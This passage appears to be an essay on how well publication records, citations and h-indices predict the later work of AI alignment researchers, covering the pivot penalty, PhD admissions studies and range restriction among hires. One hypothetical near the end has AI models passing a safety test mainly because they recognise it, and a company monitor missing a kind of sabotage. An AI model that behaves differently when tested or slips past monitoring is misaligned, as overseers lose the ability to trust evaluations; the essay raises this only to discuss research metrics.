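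By the model's estimates, luck accounts for just over 80% of the variation in citations between single papers, on a logarithmic scale, and Q accounts for the rest, so one paper is a poor guide to its author's Q. If an employer compared two physicists by one random paper each, the one with the higher Q would have the more cited paper about 64% of the time. If the employer averaged citations over three papers each, on the same scale, the one with the higher Q would have the higher average about 72% of the time. With 20 papers each, this would rise to about 86%.

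Sinatra and colleagues estimated that the error in Q falls below 10% once a scientist has published 20 papers. Few people applying for their first alignment job have that many, and their recent papers have not had ten years to collect citations. The study also leaves out people who published a few papers and then quit academia, so its physicists had already been through years of selection.

Q may reflect something other than talent. Sinatra and colleagues note that the mathematics would be the same if it did, and they do not know how much Q depends on a scientist's education or institution. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, showed that the finding could also be explained by a modified version of a model in which scientists pick papers at random and copy citations from those papers' reference lists. If part of Q comes from working in a famous group, an applicant's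 Q may fall when they leave that group for an alignment job.

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) presents a model of careers in which a person's work has unusually high impact during certain periods. An employer who hires a researcher at the end of such a period may expect too much of their later work.

Forecasts of scientists' careers can also look much better than they are. One popular measure is the h-index, the largest number n for which a researcher has n papers with at least n citations each. It never falls. Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, showed that even if researchers' yearly gains were random, their h-index after t years would correlate with their h-index d years later at:

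√(t ÷ (t + d))

Five years into a career, this gives a correlation of 0.71 with the h-index five years later, without distinguishing good researchers from bad ones. A running total of conference papers has the same flaw, because later totals include the earlier papers. An employer therefore learns very little from noticing that hires with long publication lists still have longer lists five years later.

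Penner and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing separate five-year periods and counting only papers and citations from within each period. Their data covered 762 scientists in physics, biology and mathematics. Past success correlated weakly with future success among prominent physicists, and much more weakly among young researchers such as assistant professors. They did not think the existing models were good enough to use in hiring.

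Munkácsy, Herman and Győrffy (2022), in *Comparison of scientometric achievements at PhD and scientific output ten years later*, found more encouraging results among 4,790 Hungarian researchers. They counted the papers each person published in top-quarter journals as first, last or corresponding author, both in the five years before finishing a PhD and five to ten years after it. The correlation between the two counts was 0.54 in mathematics, 0.44 in engineering, 0.39 in physics and 0.23 in medicine.

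Machine learning is probably closest to mathematics and engineering, so early papers may be moderately good evidence of how much an applicant will publish later. They may be weaker evidence of how good the work will be. The Hungarian researchers were about 60 years old on average, so most of them wrote their early papers long before AI could help. The correlation is probably lower for people who used AI to help produce their early papers.

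### Changing fields

Someone who moves from computer vision to alignment loses some advantages, such as knowing which published results to distrust and which ideas other people have already tried. Hill and colleagues (2025) found in *The pivot penalty in research* that papers do worse the further they are from an author's earlier work.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the working paper's data but thought its findings might have other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also questioned measuring a change of direction by journals instead of fields, and thought the benefits of changing direction deserved more attention.

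The penalty probably applies to alignment, but some changes of field are smaller than they look on a CV. A researcher who has spent years finding inputs that fool image classifiers can use similar methods to attack a language model's safeguards, while someone who has published on chip efficiency may have to learn almost everything from the beginning.

The penalty should also shrink with time, since a researcher's third alignment project is no longer far from their previous work. An employer that needs results within six months therefore has more reason to worry about the penalty than one that can wait two years. Even when the penalty is large, the newcomer can be the better hire. An outstanding researcher could lose a quarter of their usual impact by changing fields and still do better work than a mediocre one who has always studied alignment.

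MATS's scoring formula discounts distant experience, somewhat like a pivot penalty. Hill and colleagues' finding supports some discount, but not MATS's figure of 0.60.

Zhuchkova and Bekova (2023) also found that relevance matters. In *Building a strong foundation*, a survey of 985 graduates of Russian doctoral programmes, research experience related to the dissertation topic was the only part of a student's earlier record associated with a successful defence; unrelated research, teaching and academic achievements were not. Even that association disappeared in part of their analysis.

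### Predicting who will do well in a PhD

Like alignment employers, doctoral programmes choose people for research based on their applications. The programmes can later count what those people publish.

In *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017) studied 280 students who began biomedical PhDs at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. They grouped the students by how many papers they published and found no reliable difference between the groups in test scores, grades, months of earlier research or interview ratings. The ratings came from half-hour interviews with individual academics and were available for only 142 students.

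Referees' ratings did differ. On a scale from 1 ("exceptional") to 5 ("below average"), students who went on to publish at least three first-author papers averaged 1.60, and those who were only ever middle authors averaged 1.93. Students who published nothing averaged 1.82, which was too close to 1.60 for the researchers to rule out chance.

These referees gave an average rating of 1.74, which fits alignment employers' complaint that professors praise everyone. The small differences between their ratings were still somewhat informative. Having to choose one of five grades on the form may have helped.

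Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, also found that scores on the GRE, the standard American graduate admissions test, did not usefully predict which students at Vanderbilt University would finish their PhDs or publish more first-author papers. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2024), in *Making the grade?*, advise employers outside universities to consider whether academic performance is relevant to the particular job.

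A PhD student's research environment may matter more than their earlier record. *Do successful PhD outcomes reflect the research environment rather than academic ability?* found that the supervisory team and having a scholarship were the strongest and most consistent predictors of what students achieved. Undergraduate performance and earlier research training were unrelated to students' achievements. This is another reason for employers to ask how much help a graduate had before comparing publication counts.

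Alignment employers usually have more evidence than these admissions committees did, because many applicants for research jobs have already finished a thesis or several papers. This should make the employers' predictions more accurate.

### What a manager can learn from colleagues

A hiring manager who wonders whether strong records matter may simply look at the people already on the team. This can be very misleading.

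Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lab, and the strength of their records correlates at 0.5 with the quality of their later research. The lab hires the 50 with the strongest records. The correlation among those 50 follows from a standard formula:

Correlation among hires = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of records among the hires divided by the spread among applicants. If records follow a bell curve and employers hire the top 5%, u is about 0.37, so a correlation of 0.5 among applicants falls to about 0.21 among the hires. The correlation falls because the hires' records are all excellent and differ little, while everything else that affects their research varies as much as it does among applicants.

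In this example, the average hire would do better research than about 85% of the applicants, so hiring by record worked well, but the manager can't see this. Of two random applicants, the one with the stronger record would do better research 67% of the time, but for two random hires this falls to about 56%. In about a quarter of 12-person teams, stronger records would seem to go with worse research, purely by chance. A manager who concluded that records were useless and ignored them would hire worse people.

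Range restriction may explain part of what Hall and colleagues found. Their students' scores on the math section of the admissions test had a standard deviation of about 17 percentile points, compared with 29 among all test takers. This much narrowing would reduce a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.33, which a study of 280 students should still have detected. However, the university may have accepted some students with low scores because they were impressive in other ways, and this can distort the correlation even more.

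Imagine that another lab gives applicants one score for their record and one for their judgement about safety. Each score averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and the two are unrelated among applicants. The lab adds the scores and hires the top 10%, which means a total of at least 118. Someone who scores 70 for their record then needs only 48 for judgement, while someone who scores 50 needs 68.

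Among the people this lab hires, record and judgement would correlate at about −0.7. Hires with a record score of 70 would average about 57 for judgement, while those with a record score of 50 would average about 72. The manager would work with brilliant machine learning researchers who seem naive about safety and wise colleagues with thin CVs, and could easily conclude that a strong record is a warning sign.

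The manager would be wrong, because a new applicant's record would not predict their judgement. Even the colleagues who seem naive have better judgement than the average applicant. Selection can also hide a positive relationship. If record and judgement correlated at +0.3 among applicants, the correlation among the hires would still be about −0.5.

Some complaints that strong machine learning records mislead employers could have arisen this way, as could a belief that people from the AI safety community are weak engineers. A lab could avoid creating the pattern between unrelated qualities by setting a separate minimum for each instead of adding them up, but it would then reject people who were outstanding at one and slightly below the minimum on the other.

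The way MATS selects fellows probably also makes the pattern Kidd observed harder to see among them. MATS has reason to accept people without research experience mainly when they are impressive in other ways, which should narrow the gap between them and experienced fellows. If experienced fellows still do much better, experience may matter even more among applicants in general.

Employers could reduce these errors by keeping every applicant's scores and later checking what the rejected applicants had done. Hiring a few people just below their usual standard on one measure would be a better test. MATS may already have such cases among the low scorers whom Neel Nanda's process advanced. If those he accepted later earned ratings as good as other fellows', the usual score would be failing to identify some capable researchers.

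### What counts as good safety research

Even an employer with complete data on every applicant would have to decide whose research turned out to be good, and alignment researchers have no agreed way to measure this.

Other employers have a milder version of the problem. Studies of hiring often measure performance by a supervisor's overall rating, and Sackett and colleagues complain that these studies do not explain what the rating covers. Sackett and colleagues assumed that such ratings have a reliability of 0.60, where 1 would mean no random error. At that level, a true correlation of 0.5 between a hiring criterion and performance would appear as about 0.39. A recent estimate for managers' jobs was only 0.46. Researchers who choose their own questions may be as hard to rate as managers.

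Statisticians can correct for random error in ratings, but not for a mistake that all the raters share. If everyone on a panel believes in the same unpromising approach to alignment, they will agree about who is good at it, and their ratings will look very reliable.

Citations don't depend on a supervisor's opinion, but they measure attention, and some of it is careless. Simkin cites research that used misprints in references to estimate that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. Citations also take years to accumulate. An employer that waited ten years to count them, as Sinatra and colleagues did, could not judge the work of someone it hired in 2026 until at least 2036, about three years after Kidd's central date for AGI.

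Citation counts may also favour less useful research. Suppose one researcher creates a test for dangerous behaviour that is cheap to run. Every AI company reports its score, and the paper gets 2,000 citations, although models pass mainly because they recognise the test. Another researcher discovers that a company's monitoring system misses a certain kind of sabotage and tells the company privately. The company fixes the system, but the researcher gets no citations for the discovery. If employers relied on a study that measured success by citations, they would look for more people like the first researcher.

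Other ways of measuring research quality also have faults. Counting job offers reflects whatever employers already look for. Counting the methods that labs adopt favours people who work at labs and methods that also improve products. Experts could rate the research directly, but they disagree about which agendas are worth pursuing, and some of the work concerns AI systems that do not exist yet.

An employer can more easily judge whether these records predict good research by considering a particular job. A team that evaluates new models could record how often colleagues later find a serious error in each person's results. An organisation that wants new research agendas could ask outside experts after three years which of its projects had changed their minds. A long list of publications might predict success at one of these jobs and be almost useless for the other.
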